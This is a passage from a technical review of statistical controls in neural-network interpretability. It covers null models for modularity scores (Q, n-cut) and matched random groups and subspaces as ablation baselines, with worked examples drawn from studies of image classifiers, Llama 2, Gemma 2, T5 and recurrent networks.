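where c_i is the group of node i, and δ is 1 if two nodes share a group and 0 otherwise. The term k_i k_j/2m is the edge strength expected between i and j if every node kept its total strength but the edges joined nodes at random.

Suppose that neurons 1, 2 and 3 all have edges to each other, neurons 4, 5 and 6 do too, and one more edge joins 3 to 4. All seven edges have strength 1, so 2m = 14. Each triangle contains three of the seven edges and 7 of the 14 edge ends. For these two groups,

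$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36, \qquad \text{n-cut} = \frac{1}{7} + \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.29.$$

Putting all six neurons in one group gives Q = 0, and dividing them into the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 gives only 0.08.

The right comparison for the Q an algorithm finds is the highest Q that the same search finds in randomised graphs. Q already subtracts what a random graph would give, but that subtraction is only right for groups chosen in advance, and the algorithm chooses them after seeing the edges. Suppose we replace edges 1–2 and 5–6 with 1–5 and 2–6, so that every neuron keeps the same number of edges. The original groups now have a Q of 0.07, but an algorithm would find that separating neurons 1 and 5 from the other four gives 0.12. There are 203 ways to divide six nodes into groups and about 52 trillion ways to divide 20, so a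 search through a large random graph will nearly always find a division with a positive Q.

### Shuffled weights in image classifiers

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison for n-cut in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They trained multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They built graphs from the absolute weights, both before and after pruning small weights until 90% of all weights were zero. They then divided each graph into 12 groups using spectral clustering, which approximately minimises n-cut.

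They compared the trained networks with untrained ones and with shuffled versions of themselves. They made each shuffled version by randomly rearranging the weights within each layer's matrix, then ran the clustering again. Shuffling preserves the architecture and the exact set of weights in each layer, including the zeros, but not the arrangement of the weights or the total strength at each neuron.

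The table gives the average n-cut over five training runs, and the number of runs in which the trained network had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02. Dropout silences random neurons during training, while L1 and L2 regularisation penalise the absolute and squared sizes of the weights. The convolutional networks (CNNs) are image classifiers, and the nodes in their graphs are channels instead of single neurons. VGG is a larger CNN, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

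| Network and data | Training | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Runs below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | Pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | L2, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | Pruned | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
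| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | Dropout, pruned | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | L1, pruned | 9.94 | 4.59 | 0 of 5 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | L2, pruned | 8.52 | 8.75 | 3 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Unpruned | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2, unpruned | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2, pruned | 10.75 | 9.76 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Unpruned | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
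| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and L2, pruned | 6.14 | 7.99 | 4 of 5 |

The perceptrons trained without regularisation or with dropout had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles in every run, both before and after pruning, but the difference was small. An n-cut of 8.88 with 12 groups means that 74% of a group's edge weight leads outside it, against 77% in the shuffled networks. Comparing the trained perceptrons with untrained ones, which had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, makes training look more important than it is, because most of the fall from about 10.3 to 8.88 also appears in the shuffled networks. That part comes from the sizes of the weights and the number of zeros, and only about a fifth of the fall comes from how training arranged the weights.

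Networks trained with L1 regularisation were far less clusterable than their shuffles. This difference is probably due more to the shuffles than to the networks. L1 leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. In a working network, the large weights must meet at the same neurons to carry a signal from the pixels to the output, which connects them into one core. Shuffling scatters them, and the graph breaks into small groups of neurons that are easy to cut apart. Filan and colleagues saw a similar effect in a few networks trained with L2, where small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest and the n-cut was near zero. They considered these values misleading and retrained the networks.

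They also tried a stricter null model that shuffles only the non-zero weights, so the same neurons stay connected. The representative perceptrons they tested still had lower n-cuts than these shuffles. But the stricter shuffles had lower n-cuts than the ordinary ones, especially with dropout, so which connections survive pruning also explains part of the clustering.

Each of six larger published models, trained on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet, had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles. ResNet-34 had an n-cut of 6.318 and its shuffles averaged 6.375, a difference of less than 1%. The shuffles varied by only about 0.001, so this difference is dozens of standard deviations.

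Raw n-cuts of networks with different architectures are hard to compare, because depth alone can lower the n-cut. Suppose a network has 24 layers of neurons, with the same total weight between each pair of adjacent layers. Dividing it into 12 groups of two adjacent layers gives an n-cut of about 5.7, whatever the individual weights are. Shuffling weights within layers preserves this effect, so comparing a network's n-cut with those of its shuffled versions accounts for it.

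The result also depends on the number of groups. Filan and colleagues compared 40 pruned perceptrons with 320 shuffles each. All 40 had lower n-cuts than every one of their shuffles when divided into seven groups, but none did when divided into two. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups in its main experiments. Those experiments included ten perceptrons trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images without dropout, five of which were less clusterable than all of their shuffles.

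### Whether the groups have separate functions

Filan and colleagues tested a natural explanation for these groups, that different parts of the network do different jobs, by training perceptrons on images of random pixels with random labels. With 3,000 such images and no dropout, the networks memorised every label. After pruning, their n-cut averaged 8.75, against 9.15 for their shuffles, and all ten networks had lower n-cuts than all 50 shuffles. The corresponding figures for MNIST were 8.88 and 9.18, so the networks that memorised noise were at least as clusterable as those that learned to read digits.

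Training steps alone did not have this effect. Pruned networks trained on 60,000 random images, too many for them to memorise, had the same average n-cut as their shuffles (about 9.3). Some learning seems necessary, but what the network learns doesn't matter much.

This badly weakens the functional reading. Random images have no strokes or shapes in common, so the task has no natural parts for the groups to specialise in. The network might still store some images in one group and some in another, but a researcher wouldn't recognise that as a function. The groups in a network trained on MNIST may still have functions, but a low n-cut can't establish that they do.

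A further experiment comes closer to testing for topic-specialised subnetworks. The researchers mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If separate parts of a network handled the two kinds of image, a network trained on both should be more clusterable than a network trained on either alone. Instead, its n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. The researchers warn that the line images are artificial, so the result may not generalise.

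Another test gave some support to the idea. The networks saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum, which they could do by processing each half of the image separately. In the control images, both halves showed the same digit and the answer was that digit. After pruning, the n-cut of the adding networks was 0.72 below that of their shuffles, compared with 0.11 for the controls. The same experiment with clothing was less clear. The adding networks were again further below their shuffles than the controls were, but their n-cut was higher (8.64 against 8.45).

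Clusters can also come from the initial weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags before training, then strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After training on MNIST and pruning, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 when the weights were shuffled, with no loss of accuracy. This gap is about 11 times the usual one, even though the tags were unrelated to the digits. Comparing the trained weights with the initial ones would show where such clusters came from, which a weight shuffle does not do.

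In networks of ReLU neurons, n-cut can change even when the function the network computes does not. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the graph changes. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low n-cut, they had to fix the scale of each neuron's incoming weights, because otherwise training could lower the n-cut by rescaling weights without making the network any more modular.

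### Why rewired edges are a poor baseline for correlations

For graphs of activations, researchers often borrow a null model from brain imaging. For *Dissociable changes in functional network topology underlie early category learning*, Soto, Bassett and Ashby (2014) scanned ten people who were learning to sort striped patterns into two categories. They divided the relevant brain areas into 742 small regions and joined regions whose activity correlated above a threshold. They then searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

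For comparison, they made 100 rewired copies of each graph. They rewired a graph by repeatedly replacing two edges, A–B and C–D, with A–C and B–D. This preserves the number of edges at every region but randomizes which regions are connected. The real graphs had an average Q of 0.18 and the rewired ones 0.04, a difference that was consistent across participants (p < 0.001). The number of edges at each region therefore cannot explain the high Q. A split into groups is not evidence of modularity by itself, since the rewired graphs also split into groups, 7.7 on average compared with 4.3 for the real ones.

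The comparison doesn't show that the brain is more modular than other correlated data. Correlations constrain each other in a way that rewired edges do not. If A tracks B and B tracks C, then A tends to track C, because

$$r_{AC} \ge r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}.$$

If neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.28, and it will be 0.64 if A and C are related only through B. Rewiring the graph does not preserve this constraint. It can join A to B and B to C at 0.8 while giving A and C a correlation of zero, which no real data could produce. A graph of correlations therefore contains far more triangles than its rewired copies, even if it has no modules.

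A hypothetical layer shows how large the effect can be. It has 1,000 neurons and two independent inputs, x and y, with equal variance. Each neuron outputs x cos θ + y sin θ, and the angles θ are evenly spaced around a circle. The correlation between two neurons is the cosine of the difference between their angles. The neurons' preferences change gradually around the circle, so the layer has no distinct groups.

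Suppose a researcher joins every pair of neurons with a correlation above 0.5, which are the pairs within 60 degrees of each other. Each neuron is then connected to a third of the others. Two neighbours of the same neuron are connected to each other 75% of the time, but only about a third of the time after rewiring. Cutting the ring into three or four equal arcs gives a Q of about 0.42, compared with less than 0.05 for the rewired graphs. The researcher would report overwhelming evidence for modules, although the layer has none.

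Cuts that could go anywhere are a warning sign. Rotating all the arcs by 20 degrees would leave Q unchanged, so repeated searches would return different groups. Large graphs often have many different divisions with nearly the same Q. Soto and colleagues therefore ran the search 100 times on each graph and combined the results. Reporting how much the runs disagree would be just as useful.

### Null models made for correlations

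MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, argue that the random-graph term in Q also biases the search for groups when the edges are correlations, and that the bias grows as the true groups become more unequal in size.

For example, suppose a layer has one group of 90 neurons and one of 10. Neurons in the same group have a correlation of 1, and neurons in different groups have a correlation of 0. If we include each neuron's correlation with itself, the total strength is 90 for a neuron in the large group and 10 for one in the small group, and 2m is 8,200. The expected correlation between two neurons in the large group is 90 × 90 / 8,200 = 0.99, so their actual correlation of 1 adds almost nothing to Q. Two neurons in the small group have an expected correlation of 0.01 and add about 80 times as much. With real, noisy data, maximizing Q would do little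 to keep the large group together.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli, who apply their method to share prices, replace this term with one from random matrix theory. Every correlation matrix is a sum of patterns, and the eigenvalue of each pattern measures how much of the variation it explains. If N neurons were independent and the researcher recorded T independent observations of each, then for large N and T nearly all the eigenvalues would lie between

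$$\left(1-\sqrt{N/T}\right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left(1+\sqrt{N/T}\right)^2.$$

With 1,000 neurons and 4,000 prompts, this range is 0.25 to 2.25. The method treats patterns with eigenvalues up to 2.25 as noise, subtracts them from the correlation matrix, and looks for groups in what remains.

A researcher can also subtract the largest pattern. In finance this is the "market mode", the tendency of all shares to rise and fall together. In a neural network, it might be a tendency of most neurons to be more active on some texts than others. Not every data set has such a pattern. *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) applied the method to records of dengue fever, could not identify one, and subtracted only the noise.

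Applying this to a transformer takes a lot of data, because the formula requires more observations than neurons. For one layer of Mistral-7B, that means more than 14,336 observations, and tokens from the same text don't count as independent ones. The method also wouldn't help with the ring of neurons. The ring's two shared inputs produce two very large eigenvalues, so the method would treat its smooth gradient as correlation rather than noise.

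A null model can also preserve each unit's total correlation with all the others, as *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) does. The paper shows that results depend heavily on the choice of null model. With one of MacMahon and Garlaschelli's null models, the highest Q was not significant in any of five real data sets. With a different model called H-Q-S, groups were significant in every data set, even after the paper replaced the real correlations with those predicted by its own null model. The paper concludes that H-Q-S is not suitable for finding groups.

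### Communities of weight matrices in Llama 2

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, brought graph clustering to language models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna. Their nodes are whole weight matrices, such as the one that computes attention queries in a particular layer. (They call each matrix a module and each group of matrices a community.) They built the graph in four steps:

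1. ChatGPT-3.5 listed the cognitive skills needed for each question, for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice data sets.
2. They pruned the model separately for each data set and recorded what fraction of each matrix was essential, giving less weight to data sets where pruning changed the accuracy a lot.
3. They combined the two tables into a skill profile for every matrix.
4. They multiplied the profiles of each pair of matrices, skill by skill, and added up the products to get the strength of the edge.

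They then found communities with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups as long as this raises the modularity Q, merges each group into a single node, and repeats. A chi-square test showed that the distribution of skills differed between communities of matrices (p < 0.05) for all three models at every level of pruning.

Testing whether the communities have different skill profiles is circular, because the algorithm has already grouped matrices by the similarity of their profiles. Communities found in random profiles would tend to differ too. A fairer test would shuffle the data sets in the table of skills, rebuild the whole graph, find new communities, and check whether their skills differ as much. The graph also has the same problem as a correlation graph, because if matrix A has a similar profile to B, and B to C, then A and C tend to be similar.

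Two other comparisons in the study are more informative, and both are evidence against modules for particular skills. In one, the researchers clustered the skills and compared the groups with standard categories from cognitive science, such as memory, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement, showed no clear match at any level of pruning.

Bhandari and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on data for particular skills, changing only the matrices in the matching community. For comparison, they fine-tuned equally large random sets of matrices. The community's weights changed more, but accuracy was not clearly better than with the random sets, and fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. They conclude that the models spread skills widely and depend on interaction between communities, which they compare to the brains of birds and small mammals.

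### Feature lobes in Gemma 2

Sparse autoencoder latents can also serve as nodes. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model and recorded which latents were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They tried five measures of co-occurrence as edge strengths, including the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no data.

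Spectral clustering into two groups separated latents for code and mathematics from latents for English prose. With three groups, the prose latents split into one set for short messages and dialogue and another mainly for long scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these groups lobes. Their main claim is that latents in the same lobe also have similar directions in the residual stream, although the clustering did not use those directions.

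They tested this claim in two ways. First, they clustered the latents again by direction and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. The null model shuffled the direction-based group labels among the latents, which preserves group sizes but removes any link between direction and lobe. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled values. Second, they used a classifier to predict each latent's lobe from its direction. Its accuracy on held-out latents was 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions.

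These numbers show that lobe and direction are related, but they don't measure how closely. With 16,000 latents, shuffled labels almost never agree much more than expected by chance. If both clusterings divided the latents into equal halves, chance agreement would be 50%, and agreement on just 64% of the latents would be over 900 standard deviations above chance.

Both null models also take the lobes as given. Spectral clustering returns two groups whenever it is set to find two, so neither test shows that the latents fall into separate lobes instead of varying smoothly from code to prose. Some of the relation may also come from how autoencoders work. A latent often responds to activation vectors that point roughly along the direction it adds to the reconstruction, so two latents with similar directions tend to fire on the same tokens, which puts them in the same lobe. Counting co-occurrences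 only when the two latents fire on different tokens in a block would reduce this effect. To test whether the lobes are learned, one could repeat the analysis with an autoencoder trained on activations from a randomly initialised Gemma. Its latents for common code words would also occur together.

### Declaring the graph in advance

Each of these studies made many choices before it computed anything, and different choices might have led to different groups. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes that anyone who makes a claim about a graph of a transformer should first declare:

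- which components are the nodes
- how positive, negative and one-way effects become edges
- which prompts define the graph
- which null model it will face
- which behaviour of the model the graph should predict

The paper recommends null models that preserve the architecture, the order of the layers, the proportion of possible edges that are present, and the number of edges at each node. Otherwise, it argues, claims about modularity mostly reflect how the researcher processed the data. Researchers should also state in advance what would count as failure. The groups should match functions that someone has labelled independently, such as copying or refusing a request, and the claim of modularity fails if they match no better than chance.

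The paper reports no experiments but outlines one. The nodes would be attention heads, and each edge would measure how much replacing one head's activity, a method called patching, affects another head. The researcher would then check whether the graph predicts the results of new patching experiments better than a simple count of components does. These edges measure influence instead of correlation, so they avoid the problem of A, B and C. Patching every pair of heads would be slow, so the paper suggests a faster estimate from derivatives, though it warns that this measures only the effect of very small changes.

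The proposal to predict behaviour is the most valuable part, because comparing a graph with a null model cannot show that a group does anything. The advice on null models is weaker for graphs of activations, which the paper includes among its examples. A null model that preserves only the layers and the number of edges allows combinations of correlations that no data could have, so the ring of neurons would easily score as more modular than graphs drawn from that model.

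## Random groups and random subspaces as controls for ablation

Researchers can ablate a group of neurons to test whether it does anything, but removing almost any large group lowers performance somewhat, so the test needs a control. Researchers usually remove an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, repeat this many times, and check whether removing the claimed module lowers performance more. The trained network, prompts and ablation method stay the same throughout.

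If ablating the module hurts performance on a task more than ablating the random groups does, the module's neurons matter more to that task than average neurons do. They may serve that task in particular, or they may just be unusually active neurons that every task depends on.

### What a random group must match

Removing 200 neurons usually does more damage than removing 100, so the random groups must be the same size as the module. They should also have as many neurons in each layer as the module does, because a network's later layers can sometimes compensate for damage to the early ones. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), models whose syntactic neurons lay in the last layers were more sensitive to damage there, and ablating random units did more harm as well.

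The groups should also have similar activation magnitudes. An MLP adds the vector

$$\sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

to the residual stream, where a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_i is the vector of its output weights. Setting a group to zero removes its terms from this sum. If two neurons have output weights of equal length but typical activations of 10 and 1, removing the first changes the residual stream ten times as much.

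Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and 50 of them are highly active on any text. Removing one of these 50 lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points (1 on average), whatever the subject. Removing one of the other 950 lowers it by 0.05 points. When several neurons are removed, the total loss is the sum of their individual losses. A researcher lists the 20 neurons most active on chemistry questions, and all 20 come from the highly active 50. Removing them lowers accuracy on chemistry by 20.4 points, and she claims to have found a chemistry module.

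A random group of 20 neurons contains one highly active neuron on average, so removing the group lowers the score by about 2 points. None of her 999 random groups produces a drop close to 20.4 points, so p = 1/1,000 and the false claim passes the test. She then draws 999 groups from the highly active neurons only. Removing one of these groups lowers the score by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Roughly a third of them produce at least as large a drop as her module, so the p-value rises to about 0.35. Removing the "chemistry module" would also lower the score on history questions by about 20 points.

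In a real network, she can multiply each neuron's mean absolute activation by the length of its output weight vector, sort each layer's neurons by the result, and divide them into narrow bands. She then forms the control group by replacing each neuron in the module with a random one from the same band. If she measures activation on general text, a real chemistry neuron may be matched with one that is much less active on chemistry, so the two ablations remove different amounts on the prompts she tests. Measuring activation on the chemistry prompts is stricter, but some of the matched neurons will then be chemistry neurons themselves, which can hide a real module.

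Matching random groups to a proposed module too closely can also remove part of the effect being tested. If 20 neurons each have an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 1, and the vectors all point the same way, they add a vector of length 20 to the residual stream. If the vectors point in random directions, the sum has a length of only about 4.5. Matching the groups on the length of this sum would remove the difference, but a shared output direction may be part of what makes the neurons a module.

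The property on which random groups should match the module depends on the type of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, and that a popular alternative is to replace the activation with its mean over some reference data. If a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero changes it by about 10, while setting it to its mean of 10 changes it by at most 1. With mean ablation, the random groups should therefore match the module in how much their activations vary.

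### Experiments with matched groups

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) examines audio-language models that judge from recorded speech whether a speaker has a cognitive impairment. In three models, ablating 0.5% of the MLP neurons in the decoder changed these judgments substantially more than ablating random neurons from the same layers. Because such random groups do not control for activity, the study also compares its eight strongest groups with neurons of similar activity.

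The study also includes a second task, recognising the speaker's gender. Ablating the main groups of impairment neurons left the gender predictions unchanged, while ablating neurons chosen for gender strongly affected them. A second task is important because ablating neurons that the model needs for everything might do more damage than ablating a random group, even one matched for activity.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses matched random sets of sparse autoencoder latents, rather than neurons, as controls. It studies a model that sometimes corrects itself while researchers alter its activations. Ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random latents, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, raised it slightly to 4.2%. The study used only three random sets,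 so ranking the 26 latents against them cannot give a p-value below 1/4. More random sets would show how unusual the 26 latents are among sets with similar activity.

The effect of ablating the 26 latents, or any module, might also come entirely from the most active members. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) checks this for latents that respond to a single token in Gemma 2 2B. It matches each latent with random ones of similar magnitude, and also compares the two groups within each quarter of the magnitude range. Ablating the single-token latents did more damage than ablating the random ones even in the lowest quarter, though the difference was larger in the highest.

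*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) chose the five most important attention heads in GPT-2 small on one set of data and tested them on another. The average effect of these heads on a copying task exceeded that of all 1,000 random draws of heads, including draws matched by layer (p = 0.001, the smallest possible value).

Huang also identifies an error that random groups cannot reveal. A transformer joins the outputs of a layer's heads and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them together. Setting one head's section to zero after this multiplication removes a little of every head's output. The effects measured this way barely correlated with the correct ones (0.057), and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common. Ablating random heads in the same way would repeat the error. A control also cannot help if the model already fails the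 task, because there is no accuracy for ablation to remove.

### Functional experts in T5 and Switch Transformer

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* uses random groups both to find modules and to test them. It studies T5, an ordinary transformer, and Switch Transformer, in which some MLPs consist of separate blocks of neurons called experts. Each token goes to one expert per layer. T5 has no experts, so the researchers grouped its neurons with MoEfication, which does not change the model's computations.

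The researchers scored every neuron on 576 classification problems. Of these, 529 involved telling two senses of a word apart, 39 involved recognising true facts, and 8 came from language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. A neuron's score measured how well its highest activation in a text predicted the correct label. For each problem, they marked the top-scoring 1% of neurons in each layer. If the experts had no functions, these neurons would be spread among them at random, so the number in each expert would follow a hypergeometric distribution. An expert counted as functional if its total over all problems of one kind was improbably high (p < 0.001).

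This test is too easy to pass because it treats the problems as independent. Suppose a layer has 3,200 neurons in 16 experts, and the same 32 neurons are best at all 529 word-sense problems. Each expert then contains two of these neurons on average. About a third of the experts would contain at least three by chance, and the test would place their totals at least 17 standard deviations above the expected value.

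Random partitions take account of this. The researchers divided the neurons into random groups 1,000 times, ran the same test, and averaged the results. The table gives the share of T5's experts that counted as functional:

| Network and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

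For word senses, random groups of trained neurons produce three quarters as many functional experts as MoEfication does. For language tasks, they produce almost none, so the evidence for modularity is much stronger there. The pattern is similar in Switch Transformer, where the rate of functional experts is 35.4%, against 22.6% for random groups, on word senses and 21.9%, against 0.3%, on tasks.

To test whether T5 needs these experts, the researchers split each MLP into 96 experts. In the last four layers, they added random noise to the experts whose neurons best predicted the labels of four tasks. Perturbing 10% of the experts in these layers, or about 3% of all experts in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, close to random guessing. For comparison, they perturbed the same share of individual neurons, chosen either at random or by how well they predicted the labels. Once the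 share exceeded 6%, perturbing experts lowered accuracy more than perturbing even the most predictive neurons. The researchers conclude that the neurons in an expert work together.

The noise had the same variance for every neuron, regardless of how active the neuron was. This avoids much of the problem with magnitude, although neurons with larger output weights still add more noise to the residual stream.

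The study lacks an important control, which is to perturb an equal number of randomly chosen experts. MoEfication groups neurons with similar weights, so perturbing any whole expert might do more damage than perturbing scattered neurons. The perturbation also harmed five tasks that the researchers had not used to choose the experts. This could mean that the experts serve language tasks in general, or that they do processing in the last layers that is necessary for every kind of text. Testing the perturbed model on word senses and facts would help distinguish these explanations.

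For Switch Transformer, the researchers compared the functional experts for a task with an equal number of other experts. They restricted the model to one group or the other in the last four layers, then fine-tuned it on 128 examples. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 74.45% with the functional experts and 72.78% with the others. The functional experts did better on all seven tasks, though by less than half a point on three of them. But the unrestricted model scored 73.23%, less than half a point more than the model without functional experts, so the model could largely do without them, at least after fine-tuning.

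### Selective and random pruning

Random removal can also provide a whole curve for comparison. An earlier study of separability in Meta's OPT and Galactica models removed neurons in steps, choosing those most active on code relative to general text, and measured next-token accuracy on both after each step. As a baseline, it removed random neurons instead. If random removal lowers both accuracies equally, plotting one against the other gives a diagonal line. If the model has separate neurons for code, removing them lowers accuracy on code first, and the curve bends away from the diagonal.

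The study converted the area under each curve to a percentage, where 0% means a diagonal curve and 100% means complete separation. Code and general text were up to about 65–75% separable in the larger models and 45–65% in the smaller ones. Python was much harder to separate from other code, at about 20–35% in the larger models and 0–20% in the smaller ones, where selective removal was almost indistinguishable from random removal.

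This method partly controls for activation magnitude, because removing highly active neurons that serve all text makes code and prose accuracy fall faster but mostly moves the model further along the same curve. However, the study calculated its percentages relative to a perfect diagonal. If code is easier to disrupt than prose, random removal will also produce a curve that bends away from the diagonal, so distance from the random-removal curve would be a better measure.

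*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) applies the same approach to more models. In OPT-6.7B, removing code neurons multiplied perplexity on code by 64 and doubled it on the Pile. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so average surprisal rose by six bits per token on code and one bit on the Pile. The Pile contains code, which probably accounts for some of the one-bit rise.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*. They removed the neurons that seemed least important to models specialised in mathematics or code. This preserved accuracy better than random pruning did, which they take as evidence of task-specific neurons. They scored importance from activations, so a control matched for activation magnitude would be useful. If the low-scoring neurons are just less active, removing them should do less harm whatever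 their function.

### Why a random direction is a weak control

When the claimed module is a direction in the residual stream, researchers ablate it by replacing each activation vector h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the unit vector in that direction. Ablating a random direction as a control removes almost nothing in a space with thousands of dimensions. A random direction's expected squared overlap with any fixed direction is 1/d in d dimensions, so in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, ablating one removes on average about 0.024% of the activation vector's squared length.

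*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that ablating directions for concepts reduced the separation of those concepts 2,552 times as much as ablating a typical random direction. The paper acknowledges that this baseline reflects the number of dimensions rather than anything about concepts. The number of dimensions also affects claims that two tasks have separate subspaces when the evidence is that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that random low-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions are 88.7 degrees apart on average.

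A researcher can at least check that her random ablation changes the model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction at all 80 layers of a model hardly changed how often a particular behaviour occurred (19 and 23 times in two sets of 50 answers, compared with 21 and 23 before), but it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the answers. The random ablation could have changed this many answers even if it removed much less than ablating the chosen direction, because a tiny change can alter one word and then everything after it.

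A stricter control matches the variance along each ablated direction. The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction that carries 5% of the total variance carries about 200 times as much as the average direction. The researcher can compare such a direction with random linear combinations of the top principal components, keeping only combinations with about the same variance.

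For steering, where researchers add a vector instead of removing one, the control should be a random vector of the same length. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* found that steering changed its models' judgments about impairment, but after correction for multiple tests, the effect was no larger than that of random vectors of equal length. The study therefore bases its causal claim on the ablations.

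In a small network, removing a random subspace can do more damage than removing the chosen one. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines transformers with only 64 coordinates in the residual stream. Removing the subspace a probe used to read bracket nesting depth barely affected the models' behaviour. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension did far more damage when the dimension was low. The location of the ablation also mattered, since removing the probe's subspace from the vectors that attention heads use to choose tokens sharply reduced attention to the most recent unclosed bracket.

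### Learned subspaces in recurrent networks

A random subspace is an especially weak control if the researcher has searched for the subspace that gives the best result. Saha and colleagues carry out such a search. They learn a matrix Q that turns an activation vector h into z = Qh, then divide z into one part for each of two functions and a remainder. To ablate a function, they set its part to zero and convert the result back with the inverse of Q. They compare three kinds of map:

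- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each part is a group of neurons.
- An orthogonal map rotates the space, so each part is a set of perpendicular directions that can involve every neuron.
- An invertible map can also stretch and shear the space, so the directions no longer have to be perpendicular.

Their double dissociation index (DDI) is

$$\text{DDI} = \max\{0,\ \min(T_1, T_2) - \max(S_1, S_2)\},$$

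where T₁ and T₂ are the falls in accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations target, and S₁ and S₂ are the falls on the tasks that they should spare. The index is positive only if the smaller of the two intended effects exceeds the larger of the two side effects.

In one experiment, ten recurrent networks with 256 units received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal for which of the two to report. Average accuracy was 87.2% on both tasks. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion to 50.8% and on colour to 83.6%. Ablating the colour subspace lowered accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. With these averages, the index is

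$$\min(0.364,\ 0.314) - \max(0.036,\ 0.026) = 0.278.$$

Each task has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. Even a perfect dissociation would therefore score only about 0.37.

Only invertible maps produced this result, and permutations and rotations scored close to zero. An obvious objection is that such a flexible map could manufacture a dissociation in any network. Saha and colleagues tested this with two controls:

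| Map | Keeps | Destroys | Average DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with true targets | | | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same singular values | How strongly the map stretches the space | The orientation of the map | 0.0009 |
| Refitted to shuffled targets | The network's activity and the fitting objective | The link between activity and correct answers | 0.010 |

None of the 100 random maps and five shuffled refits made for each network reached that network's learned value. The random maps show that stretching the space is not enough, but they are easy to beat because nobody optimised them. The index also sets negative values to zero. If the four effects of an ablation differed only by chance, both intended effects would exceed both side effects about one time in six, so most random maps would score exactly zero.

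The shuffled refits are more informative because they repeat the search, as a permutation test should. With five refits, the smallest possible p-value for one network is 1/6. But the learned map scored highest in all ten networks, which would happen by chance about once in 60 million times.

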